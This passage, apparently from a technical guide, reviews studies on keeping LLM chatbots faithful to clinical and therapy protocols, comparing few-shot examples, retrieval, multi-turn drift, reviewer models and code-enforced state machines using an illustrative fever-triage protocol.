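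The design also can't isolate the effect of retrieval. The closest comparison is between configurations 2 and 3, which both used GPT-4o. Empathy was 0.18 points lower with retrieval, and alliance was 0.25 points higher on a 40-point scale. These small differences could have come from the chain analysis instead. Configuration 4 also changed the model, and its replies averaged 133 words, twice as many as configuration 2's. Reply length did not correlate significantly with the ratings, but the change of model could explain configuration 4's higher scores.

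An automatic empathy classifier did find significant differences, but it gave configuration 4 the lowest score for exploring feelings, while the caregivers gave it the highest. The classifier was trained on single replies rather than whole conversations, so its scores are weak evidence about a therapy session. The caregivers' scores also have limits, because caregivers could bring a different problem to each chatbot, and some problems may have been easier to discuss.

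Wang and colleagues conclude that the study "demonstrated the effectiveness of using a combination of prompting techniques", though they acknowledge that the best configuration's advantage was not statistically significant. Their results support the narrower conclusion that caregivers generally liked all four chatbots. Every configuration included examples, and any that added retrieval also added new clinical content, so the trial couldn't show that the combination was better than either technique alone.

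The trial didn't measure adherence either. Some caregivers were disappointed that after eight turns the chatbot was still assessing their situation and had given no advice. A therapist might see this as a sign that the chatbot was following the protocol. To find out, someone would have to check the transcripts for the steps of problem-solving therapy.

### The tuberculosis study

Several of the same researchers found that retrieval could make replies worse. In *Transforming Tuberculosis Care*, Filienko, Nizar and colleagues (2025) used GPT models to draft Spanish replies to patients for nurses and social workers to check before sending. The examples were meant to teach the model local language and empathy, while retrieval supplied medical facts from tuberculosis guidelines. Clinical experts rated the drafts' medical accuracy from 1 to 5.

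| Prompt | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|
| Spanish instructions only | 3.6 |
| Examples | 4.4 |
| Retrieval | 3.2 |
| Examples and retrieval | 4.0 |
| Examples, retrieval and classification | 4.2 |

Examples raised accuracy by 0.8 and retrieval lowered it by 0.4. Combining them raised it by 0.4, exactly the sum of the two effects. The team attributes the drop from retrieval to imprecise search results. When a patient asked whether painkillers were safe to take with tuberculosis medicine, the search returned a warning that all tuberculosis drugs can harm the liver, and the model's reply was too cautious.

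However, the prompts differed in more than these two techniques. The version with retrieval alone had only two short sentences of instructions, to leave room for the passages, while the version with examples also had detailed instructions and a list of common side effects. The accuracy scores come from only five questions, and at least two of them closely resembled questions in the examples, one about whether orange or red urine was normal and one about taking painkillers. The model could have done well on both by copying the answers in its prompt.

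A separate test makes it even less clear that the examples were responsible. To protect patients' privacy, the team used an algorithm to replace words in real messages before using them as examples. At the four strongest settings, the printed sample was a string of unrelated words. Medical accuracy at those settings was 4.4, 2.6, 4.0 and 4.4, compared with 4.0 for a readable example the team wrote. The prompt still contained the detailed instructions, which may explain much of the accuracy. The drop to 2.6 at just one setting also suggests that scores from five questions are too unstable to interpret differences of 0.4.

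The model leaked private data when the researchers asked it to continue from a common phrase, "oh, something I forgot to tell you". It produced more than 40 tokens of a stored conversation, including the doctor's name. Clinics should therefore use invented patients in their examples and keep real conversations out of the document store.

The last version in the table sorted messages into emotional and informational ones, then sent each kind to a different prompt. This keeps each prompt shorter, but a message can be both emotional and informational. One patient asked when weeks of nausea would end, and the system replied with sympathy but no answer. In the fever protocol, both prompts would have to contain the safety rules, because the system needs to ask for a patient's temperature when she writes that she is frightened and feels hot.

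### Testing the combination in a clinic

Developers often combine examples and retrieval without measuring what each contributes. The review *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* found retrieval nearly as common as few-shot examples. It reports that 15 of its 20 studies used retrieval, although its table lists 14. In 18 of the studies, the developers also fine-tuned a model for the task, which makes the effect of the prompt even harder to isolate.

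A clinic can do a better comparison with its own checklist. The developer writes four versions of the prompt with the same role, rules, protocol, current step and conversation: one with nothing more, one with the examples, one with the background passages, and one with both. The developer then runs the same test patients through each version several times and compares the results for each test separately, because an overall average could hide a dangerous change. Examples might help the model handle unclear answers (test 8), while a passage about showering might lead it to give self-care advice to a patient with a high temperature (test 3). In that case, the clinic could keep the examples and have code leave out the background passages until the patient has finished the fever protocol.

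## Drift from the protocol during a conversation

Even with a prompt that produces good single replies, a model can drift, or depart from the protocol, over the course of a conversation. Often each reply looks fine by itself, so a tester has to compare the whole transcript with the protocol.

### Six kinds of departure

The table gives an example of each kind from the fever protocol and the checklist test that would catch it.

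| Departure | What has happened so far | What the assistant writes | Caught by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped question | 37.4 °C, no chills, no redness | "Good. Keep an eye on it and call us if anything changes." | Test 6 |
| Early advice | 37.4 °C, no other answers yet | "Rest and drink plenty of water. Have you had any chills?" | Test 7 |
| Loop | 37.4 °C, no chills | "Have you had any chills or shivering?" | None |
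| Following the patient's topic | She feels hot and asks about a shower | "Yes, but cover the dressing with a waterproof film first." | Test 1 |
| Softened warning | 38.6 °C | "That's a little high, so you may want to see a doctor soon." | Test 2 |
| Invented step | Three clear noes, and she knows what to monitor and when to call | "You can also take paracetamol to bring your temperature down." | None |

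A conversation can pass all eleven tests even if the assistant loops or invents steps, so the clinic needs two more. Test 12 would check whether the assistant avoided repeating a question the patient had clearly answered. Test 13 would check whether it avoided giving health advice that is in neither the protocol nor the clinic's booklet. Both matter for safety because a patient who gives up during a loop never hears what to do, and paracetamol taken on invented advice could hide a developing fever.

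### How much worse models do over several turns

Most measurements of drift come from tasks other than clinical protocols. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 tasks, such as writing code and solving maths problems. The models received either the full instruction at once or a general request from a simulated user, who then added one detail per message. Scores averaged 39% lower when the details arrived gradually. When models received the same details as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their performance with the full instruction, so rewording the instruction as separate details explains little of the loss.

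The models mainly became less consistent. The researchers ran each task ten times and defined unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores. This gap more than doubled, while the 90th percentile score fell by only 16%. One successful test conversation is therefore weak evidence that the next will go well.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 did not make GPT-4o reliable in conversation. Its unreliability fell only from 41.0 points to 31.8, compared with a drop from 17.8 to 2.8 when it had the full instruction. In a conversation, a small difference in an early reply can change the later ones.

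Newer models still do worse in conversation. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a November test of models that use software tools, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. Some of that drop may come from the grading, because the judge did not see the tool results from earlier requests. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports relative drops of up to about 30% when users change what they want partway through, much as a patient might ask about her fever and then about showering.

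Developers have released stronger models since these studies, none of which measured adherence to a clinical protocol. The fever conversation resembles the tests because the patient reveals her situation one message at a time. But Laban and Hayashi deliberately did not tell the models to expect missing details. The fever protocol lists the details the model should ask for, so the loss may be smaller.

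*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) studies emotional support, which is closer to a therapy protocol. Seven simulated people who had just learned that a relative had dementia each talked to four models, and GPT-5.4 counted how often the models offered solutions before exploring the situation. In the table, a talk-to-listen ratio above 1 means that the model did more of the talking.

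| Model | Talk-to-listen ratio | Premature problem-solving (times per conversation) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.79 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.88 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Medium | 3.26 | 4.29 |

People in acute distress can absorb little at once, so crisis support normally puts listening before advice. All four models sometimes gave advice before listening, and Mistral Medium did so far more often than the rest. The other three are too close to rank with only seven conversations each. GPT-4.1 simulated all the people seeking help, and real relatives might write more or interrupt. In triage, a fast answer is sometimes correct, as when a patient reports a temperature of 38.6 °C.

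### Why models drift

One proposed cause of this drift is that developers train general models to give quick, complete answers. Models' tendency to rush to a solution is well documented. Laban and Hayashi found that models often proposed full solutions too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept relying on those assumptions after the user had supplied the real details. In *Tell Me*, Ahalpara (2025) describes a single case in which GPT-4o, playing a therapist, turned to problem-solving as soon as a simulated client disclosed deep distress. But neither study compared a model before and after the relevant training, so the link remains a plausible guess.

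Drift might also occur because a growing conversation outweighs the fixed instructions, although the evidence that length alone causes it is weak. Waaler, Hussain and colleagues suggest in *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health* that user messages and the model's own replies reduce the instructions' influence as they fill the prompt. But when Laban and Hayashi split 31 tasks into two to eight messages, the loss appeared with two messages and changed little with more. In *ToolTurns*, too, most of the loss came at the first follow-up. These conversations were short, however, so instructions might still lose influence over an hour of therapy.

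A model may also imitate its own earlier departures from the protocol, since its replies become part of the next prompt. To test the influence of earlier replies, Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 failures (51%) but turned 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) into failures. The average score over all tasks rose by only 0.027, a small fraction of what the models had lost in conversation.

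Earlier replies can therefore cause failures, but many are useful. Some of the rescues may also be due to chance. When the researchers repeated 60 of their strongest single-reply edits, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs, even at a temperature of zero. Erasing the assistant's replies wouldn't work in the fever protocol, because a patient's "no" is meaningless without the question it answered.

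Retrieval can add to drift because each new message may bring different passages into the prompt. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models on questions that required facts from several documents. A search using the full question found 57% of the necessary passages on average, while a search using only the latest message found 27%. Together, all the searches in a conversation found 61%, but the answers were still 16% worse than when the model received the full question at once. Searching with all the user's messages reduced the loss to 12%.

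Changes in the retrieved passages can't fully explain the drop, because scores also fell by 17% without retrieval. Even when retrieval found every necessary passage for both the single question and the conversation, the conversation scored 11.6 points lower. The fever prompt avoids most of the retrieval problem because it always contains the full protocol, but the other possible causes remain.

### How small errors accumulate

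Suppose each reply adheres to the protocol with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* replies adhere is then

*P*(all adhere) = *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.98 and *n* = 20, the probability that a conversation contains no departure is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. A tester who checked single replies would pass 98% of them, yet about one conversation in three would contain a departure. The fever protocol takes about five replies if all goes well, so the probability of no departure is 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90. For 95% of twenty-reply conversations to have no departures, each reply would have to follow the protocol with probability 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.9974, or about one failure in 390 replies.

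Failures within a conversation are probably not independent of each other. In the conversations that Waaler and colleagues ran without any safeguard, all 24 replies that followed an unacceptable reply were also unacceptable. The questioner was another model that kept pushing the chatbot out of its role, so this pressure may have caused the long runs of failures as much as the chatbot's imitation of its earlier replies did.

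Whether clustering makes 0.67 too low or too high depends on how the developer measured the 98%:

- If it is an average over whole conversations, 0.67 is probably too pessimistic. Suppose half of the conversations are easy, with perfect adherence, and the rest have a rate of 0.96 per reply. The average is still 0.98, but 72% of conversations have no departures. The failures are concentrated in the difficult ones.
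- If it is the rate for replies with no earlier departure in the conversation, 0.67 is correct even without independence. However, the conversations that go wrong may go very wrong. If a departure raises the chance of another in the next reply from 2% to 60%, the average number of departures in twenty replies rises from 0.4 to about 0.9.
- If it comes from single test messages, 0.67 may be too optimistic, because models tend to do worse after the first turn. With adherence of 0.98 for the first ten replies and 0.95 for the last ten, only 49% of conversations would have no departures.

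The clinic therefore needs to test whole conversations as well as single messages. It should also check which departures occur, since the formula counts a repeated question and a softened warning equally. Some departures can be corrected during the conversation. For example, an assistant that forgets to ask about discharge can still ask before it tells the patient what to do.

### Restating, splitting and summarising

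A developer can repeat important information in the prompt at every turn. Laban and Hayashi tried this on four of their tasks:

| How the model received the details | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| One per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One per message, repeating all earlier ones each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One per message, then all of them in a final message | 76.6 | 66.5 |

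Repeating the details at every turn recovered 18% of GPT-4o's lost performance and 31% of GPT-4o mini's. Restating them once at the end worked better, but a developer can't know which of a patient's messages will be the last. In Handa and Azad's experiments, restating the details eliminated the loss for search methods that first used a model to pick out names or keywords, and reduced it for the others.

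These experiments restated what the user had said, whereas a protocol prompt would also restate the current step. *PSY-STEP* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence on restating the step. It describes a counsellor, fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, that receives its previous action and the next planned one at each turn, then decides whether to move on or stay. In simulated sessions, it scored 4.69 for counselling strategy, compared with 3.15 for a version without planning and 2.58 for GPT-4o with an ordinary counselling prompt. Adding the steps to a prompt may help less, because this model was fine-tuned to use them.

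Another option is to give the model instructions for only one stage at a time. Laban and Hayashi found no loss in performance when each message contained a separate piece of work. GPT-4o translated a document slightly better when it received two sentences at a time (40.9) than when it received the whole text (35.9). A prompt for one stage makes each turn of a protocol more like a separate piece of work. It also keeps later material, such as self-care advice, out of the prompt until the patient reaches that step.

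A prompt that covers only the current step can leave out rules that apply throughout the conversation. If a patient at step 3 reports that her temperature has risen to 38.4 °C, a prompt containing only that step's three questions would lack the threshold for treating this as urgent. The prompt for every step therefore needs to include the safety rules. The system also has to decide when a step is complete, and a developer can use program code instead of the model to make that decision.

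A running summary helps prevent skipped questions and loops. The "current step" part of the fever prompt already lists the remaining questions, and it could also record the answers, as in "Chills: no. Redness: not asked. Discharge: not asked." Laban and Hayashi similarly recommend that when a conversation goes wrong, ordinary users ask the model to consolidate what they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. GPT-4o scored 90.9 on the four tasks above when it received all the details in one list, so an accurate summary could in principle recover most of the loss.

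*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) gives another reason to rewrite the input. It points out that the simulated users in these tests never corrected a model's wrong assumptions, which let misunderstandings grow. A mediator that rewrote the user's messages to make their intent clear recovered much of the lost performance. A real patient might correct a misread temperature, but she can't point out a question that the assistant forgot to ask.

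If the model's summary records "no discharge" when the patient has only denied redness, the assistant will probably never ask about discharge. Each entry should therefore start as "not asked" and include the patient's own words once she answers. The recent messages should stay in the prompt too, although history alone may not prevent drift. Ahalpara's assistant keeps up to 3,000 tokens of conversation for this purpose, but the study did not measure whether this worked.

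### A second model that reviews drafts

Waaler and colleagues built a chatbot to teach people about schizophrenia, using GPT-4 and a 12,000-word manual divided into 28 sections. The prompt described each section, and the chatbot requested the ones it needed. It could go beyond the manual only for safe, relevant and uncontroversial information. When it did, it had to say that the manual did not support the information and tell the user to check it.

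To enforce these rules, the team added a critical analysis filter, which checks each draft before the user sees it:

1. Three judges running on GPT-3.5 review the draft. One compares it with the cited section, one looks for unsupported claims, and one checks its tone and whether the chatbot has taken on another role, such as therapist.
2. If all three accept the draft, the user receives it. If any judge warns or rejects, GPT-4 judges review it again and give a short reason for their decision.
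3. After a warning or a rejection, the chatbot receives the criticism as a reminder for later turns. After a rejection, another GPT-4 agent also edits the draft.

The team used three judges because models' judgments matched people's much more closely when each model had a narrow task. They used GPT-3.5 for the first check to save money.

For the test, a researcher talked to the chatbot with the filter off until it began to drift towards the role of an expert on social activism, social interaction or diet. GPT-4 then continued from that point as the user, asking four questions designed to draw the chatbot further into the role. The team ran this continuation three times per role with the filter on and three times with it off, which gave 36 replies for each condition.

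Three people scored each reply from 0 to 4. A reply that the manual supported received 4 points. An unsupported reply received 2 points for saying so and 2 for telling the user to check the information. A reply that did neither could still get 1 point for steering back to a permitted topic. The table shows the median score for each reply, with 3 or 4 counted as acceptable.

| Result | Filter off | Filter on |
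|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies | 3 of 36 (8%) | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Replies that scored 0 | 26 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Acceptable replies directly after an unacceptable one | 0 of 24 | 3 of 5 |

The filter greatly improved compliance and helped the chatbot recover from mistakes. Waaler and colleagues describe rule violations as "self-perpetuating" when there is no filter. The test doesn't show how much of the effect came from editing bad drafts and how much came from reminding the chatbot about its errors, and the team suggests studying the reminders separately.

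The scoring also accepts advice that a protocol would not allow. In one example, the chatbot received full marks for advice on how to show interest in a conversation, with a note that the manual did not support it and a suggestion to check with a health care provider. By the same standard, an assistant could receive full marks for recommending paracetamol to a feverish patient, as long as it added a similar disclaimer. The 81% therefore measures transparency about sources more than adherence to the protocol.

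The result may not carry over to other conversations either. The test involved no patients, and the same person designed it and wrote the chatbot's prompts. The team had also tuned the judges on scenarios similar to the test questions.

The reviewers made mistakes even in this setting. If the three GPT-3.5 judges accept a bad draft, the stronger GPT-4 judges never see it, and it enters the conversation without a warning. With the filter on, five of the nine conversations contained at least one reply that scored 0. The chatbot later returned to a score of 4 in three of them, but the other two ended on a 0. An assistant that misses an urgent direction can't rely on correcting itself later, because the patient may already have left. The researchers blame some of the misses on vague rules. The manual, for example, recommends a healthy diet without defining one, so it is unclear whether it supports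 advice to eat more vegetables. The fever checklist is more precise, so reviewers should find it easier to check replies against it.

Reviewers can also reject good replies. Waaler and colleagues checked this with ten ordinary questions about schizophrenia. The filter flagged two replies, and most raters agreed with its criticism both times. Ten questions are too few to estimate the false alarm rate. A reviewer that wrongly rejected 1% of good replies would raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of twenty-reply conversations. In the fever protocol, the fixed direction to get immediate medical attention should bypass the editing model, which could soften it.

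If a reviewer model caught 80% of departures and every departure it caught was corrected, adherence would rise from 0.98 to 0.996 per reply. Assuming departures are independent across replies, the share of twenty-reply conversations without one would rise from 67% to 92%. But the reviewer is most likely to miss the errors it would make itself. If both models treat "burning up" as proof of a high fever, the second will approve the first one's mistake. Giving the reviewer the checklist and the patient's exact words, and asking it one narrow question at a time, may reduce these shared errors. The clinic can measure the remaining errors by testing the reviewer on drafts with known departures, including all six kinds in the table above, and on correct replies that it should approve.

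## Enforcing the order of steps with program code

A second model that reviews drafts may make the same mistakes as the first. Program code is more dependable for the simplest decisions in a protocol, such as whether 37.6 is above 38.0 or whether the patient has answered all three questions. Developers can therefore put the order of steps into a state machine, which is code that records the conversation's current step and permits only the listed moves to other steps. The model then only has to interpret what the patient writes and phrase the reply.

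### The fever protocol as a state machine

*CLARITY* (2025) describes a triage assistant and gives a formal definition of its state machine. The central part is a transition function,

δ: *Q* × *W* → *Q*

where *Q* is the set of states and *W* contains every possible user message and chat history. Given the current state and the text so far, δ returns the next state. The number of possible texts is unlimited, so nobody can list all the results and check them. A developer can make much of the function checkable by splitting it in two:

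*a* = *r*(*w*)

next state = *t*(*q*, *a*)

The model performs *r*, which turns the text *w* into an answer *a* from a short list, such as "yes", "no" or "unclear". Code performs *t*, which looks up the current state *q* and the answer in a table. Clinicians can read every row of that table. For the fever protocol, which is still an illustration and not medical advice, it has seven:

| State | Task | Next state |
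|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Ask for the temperature | Above 38.0 °C: Urgent. 38.0 °C or below: Chills. Not available: Call clinic |
| Urgent | Send the fixed direction to get immediate medical attention | None |
| Chills | Ask about chills | Redness, whatever the answer |
| Redness | Ask about redness at the catheter site | Discharge, whatever the answer |
| Discharge | Ask about discharge at the catheter site | Three clear noes: Monitor. Otherwise: Call clinic |
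| Call clinic | Tell the patient to call the clinic today | None |
| Monitor | Explain what to monitor and when to call | None |

One more rule applies in every state. If the patient reports a new temperature above 38.0 °C, the code moves to Urgent.

Suppose the patient who felt hot after flushing her catheter writes five messages:

| Patient's message | Model's reading | Code's decision |
|---|---|---|
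| "I feel hot after the flush, can I still shower?" | Fever protocol | Start at Temperature and save the shower question |
| "37.6" | 37.6 °C | Not above 38.0, so move to Chills |
| "A bit shivery earlier, maybe" | Unclear | Record it and move to Redness |
| "No, the skin looks fine" | No | Record it and move to Discharge |
| "Nothing coming out. So can I shower?" | No | One answer was not a clear no, so move to Call clinic |

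At each turn, the model receives the task for the current state, the safety rules and the recent messages, and writes a reply. In the Redness state, the prompt contains no self-care advice for the model to repeat too early. After the patient finishes the protocol, the code can fetch the passage on showering so the model can answer her original question.

The code can't move to Monitor until it has recorded a temperature of 38.0 °C or below and three clear "no" answers. It has no move from Redness back to Chills, so it won't loop the conversation. A tester can run all 29 routes of the protocol through the table without calling a model, which would quickly expose a programming mistake such as "38.0 or above" in place of "above 38.0".

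Writing the same table into the prompt would not have this effect. *FASTRIC* (2025) specifies a state machine in natural language and has the model itself carry it out. It scores each run by the share of correct moves between states. In its example, a tutor for young children switches between easy and hard questions on command. A perfect run scores 21/21, and one that fails at turn 11 scores 10/21, or 0.48. A program outside the model would reject any move not listed in the table.

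### Where errors can still enter

In the fever conversation, the outcome depended on how the model labelled "a bit shivery earlier, maybe". If the model had labelled it "no", the code would have moved to Monitor and the patient would have stayed at home with no instruction to call that day, even though every move would have been permitted.

The model also chooses the protocol and words the replies. If it treats the first message as a question about hygiene, the fever protocol never starts. If it rewrites the direction to get immediate medical attention as "it might be worth seeing someone", the patient receives a softened warning even though the program is in the correct state.

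Suppose the model picks the right protocol with probability 0.95 and reads each of the three answers correctly with probability 0.98. These rates are illustrative. If the errors are independent and the patient types her temperature into a number field, the probability that the conversation follows the right path is

*P*(right path) = 0.95 × 0.98³ ≈ 0.89

About one conversation in nine would therefore contain an error, even if the code had no faults. If the model also rewords the final message and preserves its meaning 98% of the time, the probability of a conversation without errors falls to about 0.88. The clinic can prevent rewording errors in the message that directs a patient to urgent care by having the code send the clinicians' exact words.

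*Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* reports measured rates for a similar design. Its retrieval agent placed the right flowchart, out of 100, among its top three suggestions 95.29% of the time. The system interpreted simulated patients' replies, including vague, off-topic and "maybe" answers, and moved through the chart correctly 99.10% of the time. If the second rate applies to each reply, the chance of retrieving the right chart and handling three replies correctly is 0.953 × 0.991³ ≈ 0.93. This is somewhat optimistic for the fever protocol, because a system that suggests three charts must still choose one.

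The 89% treats all errors alike, but some matter more than others. Suppose every misreading turns a yes into a no or the reverse, and the patient has a normal temperature:

| Patient's true answers | Wrong outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three noes | Told to call the clinic unnecessarily | 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9% |
| One yes, two noes | Told only to monitor | 0.02 × 0.98² ≈ 1.9% |
| Two yeses, one no | Told only to monitor | 0.02² × 0.98 ≈ 0.04% |

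The protocol tolerates some mistakes because a single yes is enough to send the patient to the clinic. The developer can make it safer still by instructing the model to answer "no" only when the patient has plainly denied the symptom, and "yes" when the answer is unclear. This leads to fewer missed symptoms but more calls to the clinic.

Choosing the wrong protocol is more serious, because nothing later in the state machine can correct it. If the model chooses correctly at a rate of 0.95, one patient in twenty never reaches the question about temperature. Raising that rate to 0.99 would bring the probability of following the right path to 0.93, whereas raising the rate for each answer to 0.99 would bring it to 0.92. As a backup, the clinic can also add code that starts the fever protocol whenever a patient uses words such as "hot", "fever" or "shivering", whatever the model has decided. This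 would start the protocol too often, for example when a patient asks about a hot bath, but she would only have to answer one question about her temperature.

Some systems also use uncertain estimates to decide when to move between states. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) describes a medical consultation with nine states, from collecting symptoms to prescribing and follow-up. The code rejects any unlisted move, but leaving symptom collection requires a completeness score of at least 0.6, and leaving diagnosis requires a confidence of at least 0.7. Decisions to advance also depend on a weighted combination of two confidence measures. For the fever protocol, a completeness threshold of 0.6 would be too low, because two of the three answers the clinic needs would count as 67% and the consultation could move on without the third.

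*Output Discipline Sets the Floor* writes its safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true over time. One of them is

□(PRESCRIBE ⇒ ◇(REVIEW ∨ ABORTED))

The square means "always" and the diamond means "eventually", so whenever the consultation reaches prescribing, a review or a cancellation must follow at some point. Because the machine is finite, a program could in principle check such rules against every possible path, though the paper leaves this for future work. However, this rule would allow a patient to read the prescription before anyone reviewed it, so a rule for the fever protocol should concern what has already happened: "Whenever the state is Monitor, the record contains a temperature of 38.0 °C or below and three 'no' answers."

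### The catheter chatbot

The most direct clinical comparison comes from Lee and colleagues, whose nurses wrote the tree behind the opening of the fever protocol. Their chatbot helps people with cancer look after a catheter that enters through a vein in the arm. The team built three versions at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, each adding one component to the last:

1. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, fine-tuned on 50 dialogues with about 300 pairs of messages.
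2. The second added retrieval from the hospital's educational materials, with the three most similar passages in the prompt.
3. The third added 30 state machines with a total of 130 states and 72 yes/no branches. One of them, for fever after a heparin flush, has four states and three branches. Others have no branches at all. If the catheter tears, for example, the chatbot delivers three messages in a fixed order.

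In the third version, the model picks the state machine that fits the patient's message and gives a confidence score. If the score is at least 0.8, the chatbot enters that machine; otherwise it falls back on retrieval. Inside a machine, keyword rules interpret simple answers and the model interprets the rest. A separate call to the model then rewrites the output in patient-friendly language. The system therefore has all three sources of error: choosing the protocol, reading the answer and rewording the message.

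Its handling of unclear answers could cause particular problems. When the model labels an answer "unclear", the chatbot ends the state machine and sends the message to retrieval. A patient who says she "might" have chills would then leave the protocol just when the clinic in the fever example wants her to call. Lee and colleagues chose this design so that patients would get a timely response, but asking again or treating the answer as a yes would be safer for triage.

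Three nurses, each with at least ten years of experience with these catheters, compared the versions on 43 questions based on real patients' enquiries. For each question, they chose the most appropriate response without being told which version had produced it. A version won a question if at least two nurses chose its response.

| Topic | Questions | Won by the version with state machines |
|---|---|---|
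| Catheter care | 10 | 8 |
| Symptoms | 4 | 3 |
| Problems at the insertion site | 8 | 7 |
| Heparin flushing | 9 | 6 |
| Daily activities | 11 | 9 |
| Emergencies | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 34 |

A majority of the nurses chose the version with state machines on 34 of 43 questions, or 79%. No version won a majority on three of the others. The nurses were unanimous on 23 questions and chose the version with state machines on 20 of them. Their overall agreement was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

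Retrieval on its own brought no such gain. The nurses' preferences for the first two versions did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.999). When the nurses rated each version as a whole from 1 to 5, the retrieval version averaged only 1.67 on each of accuracy, completeness and overall quality. Each average comes from three ratings.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the hospital's documents contained too little detail for retrieval to work well. Educational leaflets are brief so that patients can understand them, and the team had split them by paragraph, which stray line breaks in PDF files can disrupt. The search also inserted three passages every time, even when they matched poorly, so irrelevant text probably distracted the model. In their methods, Lee and colleagues mention a message recommending a clinic visit if the search finds nothing relevant, but in their discussion they write that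 the search has no such fallback. A search that always returns three passages would never trigger that message.

The preference for state machines, 34 out of 43, is less certain than it appears. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the blinding may have failed, because the third version's responses were noticeably longer and involved several turns. A nurse could have recognised these responses and favoured them for resembling a real consultation. The state machines also contained consultation steps prepared by nurses, which may have improved the content of the answers as well as their order. The study can't separate the two effects, because no version included the same steps in its prompt without code to enforce them.

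The chatbot with state machines was rated 3.33 for efficiency, compared with 4.00 for the fine-tuned model alone, because it asked for one piece of information per turn. One nurse complained of many exchanges that ended with only contact details. Another described the chatbot asking about a symptom, receiving a "no", and immediately telling the patient to contact the hospital. She thought patients would wonder why they hadn't just called.

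None of the three versions used few-shot prompting. They shared a fine-tuned model and a prompt with seven instructions, so the study doesn't show whether worked examples could have produced some of the same improvement, or whether an unmodified model would have done as well with the state machines. The nurses judged how appropriate the answers were and did not check each required step. Only five of the questions concerned symptoms or emergencies, where a missed step is most dangerous, and no patients took part.

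### Scripts for therapy

Therapy has fewer yes/no answers, so a developer has to decide how much of the conversation each state should cover. In *Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents*, Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller (2024) argued that new instructions at every turn would make the conversation unnatural, so they gave each state a group of tasks. The introduction, for example, includes greeting the patient, asking for a name and answering questions. The model can take several turns over these tasks and reorder them if the patient brings something up early.

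Their script had eight sections, including an introduction, an exploration of the problem, three possible exercises and an ending. Unlike in the fever example, a model decided when a section was complete and which one came next. The team compared two versions, both using GPT-4o-mini. In one, a single model made both decisions and wrote the reply. The other used a separate call for each of these three tasks. Each version held 50 conversations with simulated patients, and GPT-4o judged whether sections were complete and whether the transitions between them were coherent.

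| Measure | One model | Several models |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to a section the script allowed | 86.8% | 94.2% |
| Coherent replies after a change of section | 96.9% | 87.6% |
| Sections complete when the system left them | 45.5% | 35.7% |
| Average time per turn | 2.8 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

Separating the decisions improved adherence to the script but made the conversations more awkward. After a change of section, the model sometimes repeated a question or ignored what the patient had just asked. The new instructions came from outside the conversation and seemed to make the model respond less to the patient's last message. The fever state machine could have the same problem, so the model that phrases the reply needs to see the patient's latest message as well as the next task.

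Code could have blocked every disallowed move, but blocking them would not always have helped. More than 80% of these moves went straight from offering exercises to ending the conversation, almost always because the simulated patient had rejected the exercises or asked to stop. The script had no route for a patient who refused, so under strict enforcement the model would have kept offering exercises to someone who wanted to leave. Clinicians therefore need to specify ways to end the conversation early as carefully as they specify the main path.

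The low completion rates are harder to interpret. Wasenmüller and colleagues examined the failures and found no clear breakdowns, mostly small omissions such as not asking whether the patient had more questions. Such an omission may be harmless in a supportive conversation, but in triage the omitted question could be the one about discharge, so code rather than the model should keep the list of answers and determine when the step is complete. The experiment used simulated patients and an older small model. Wasenmüller co-founded a company that develops a mental health chatbot, and the other two authors advise it.

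*Structure Matters* (2026) describes a therapy chatbot that leaves more of the control to code. Its twelve-state state machine is based on a flowchart for a treatment called the Self-Attachment Technique. The code requires at least two messages from the user before leaving the state that explores emotions, so that the user feels heard. It can enforce this minimum but can't check whether two messages were enough. A model then classifies the user's mood as positive or negative. If the classification is positive, the chatbot skips the questions about what happened and offers an exercise. A person who hides distress behind a cheerful message could therefore miss a phase of the therapy through a transition the code allows.

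In the first experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o asked 12.6% of the scripted questions when its prompt gave only a topic, and 96.4% when its prompt listed only the valid next steps. It missed the remaining 3.6% because listing permitted responses in a prompt doesn't force the model to use one.

Participants also rated GPT-4o with valid next steps higher than the rule-based chatbot on several measures. They gave it 3.95 out of 5 for linguistic quality, compared with the chatbot's 3.66, and 3.42 for motivation to change, compared with 2.86. GPT-4o therefore seemed less stiff than the rule-based chatbot, even though it followed the script. The differences in usability and therapeutic alliance were not significant.

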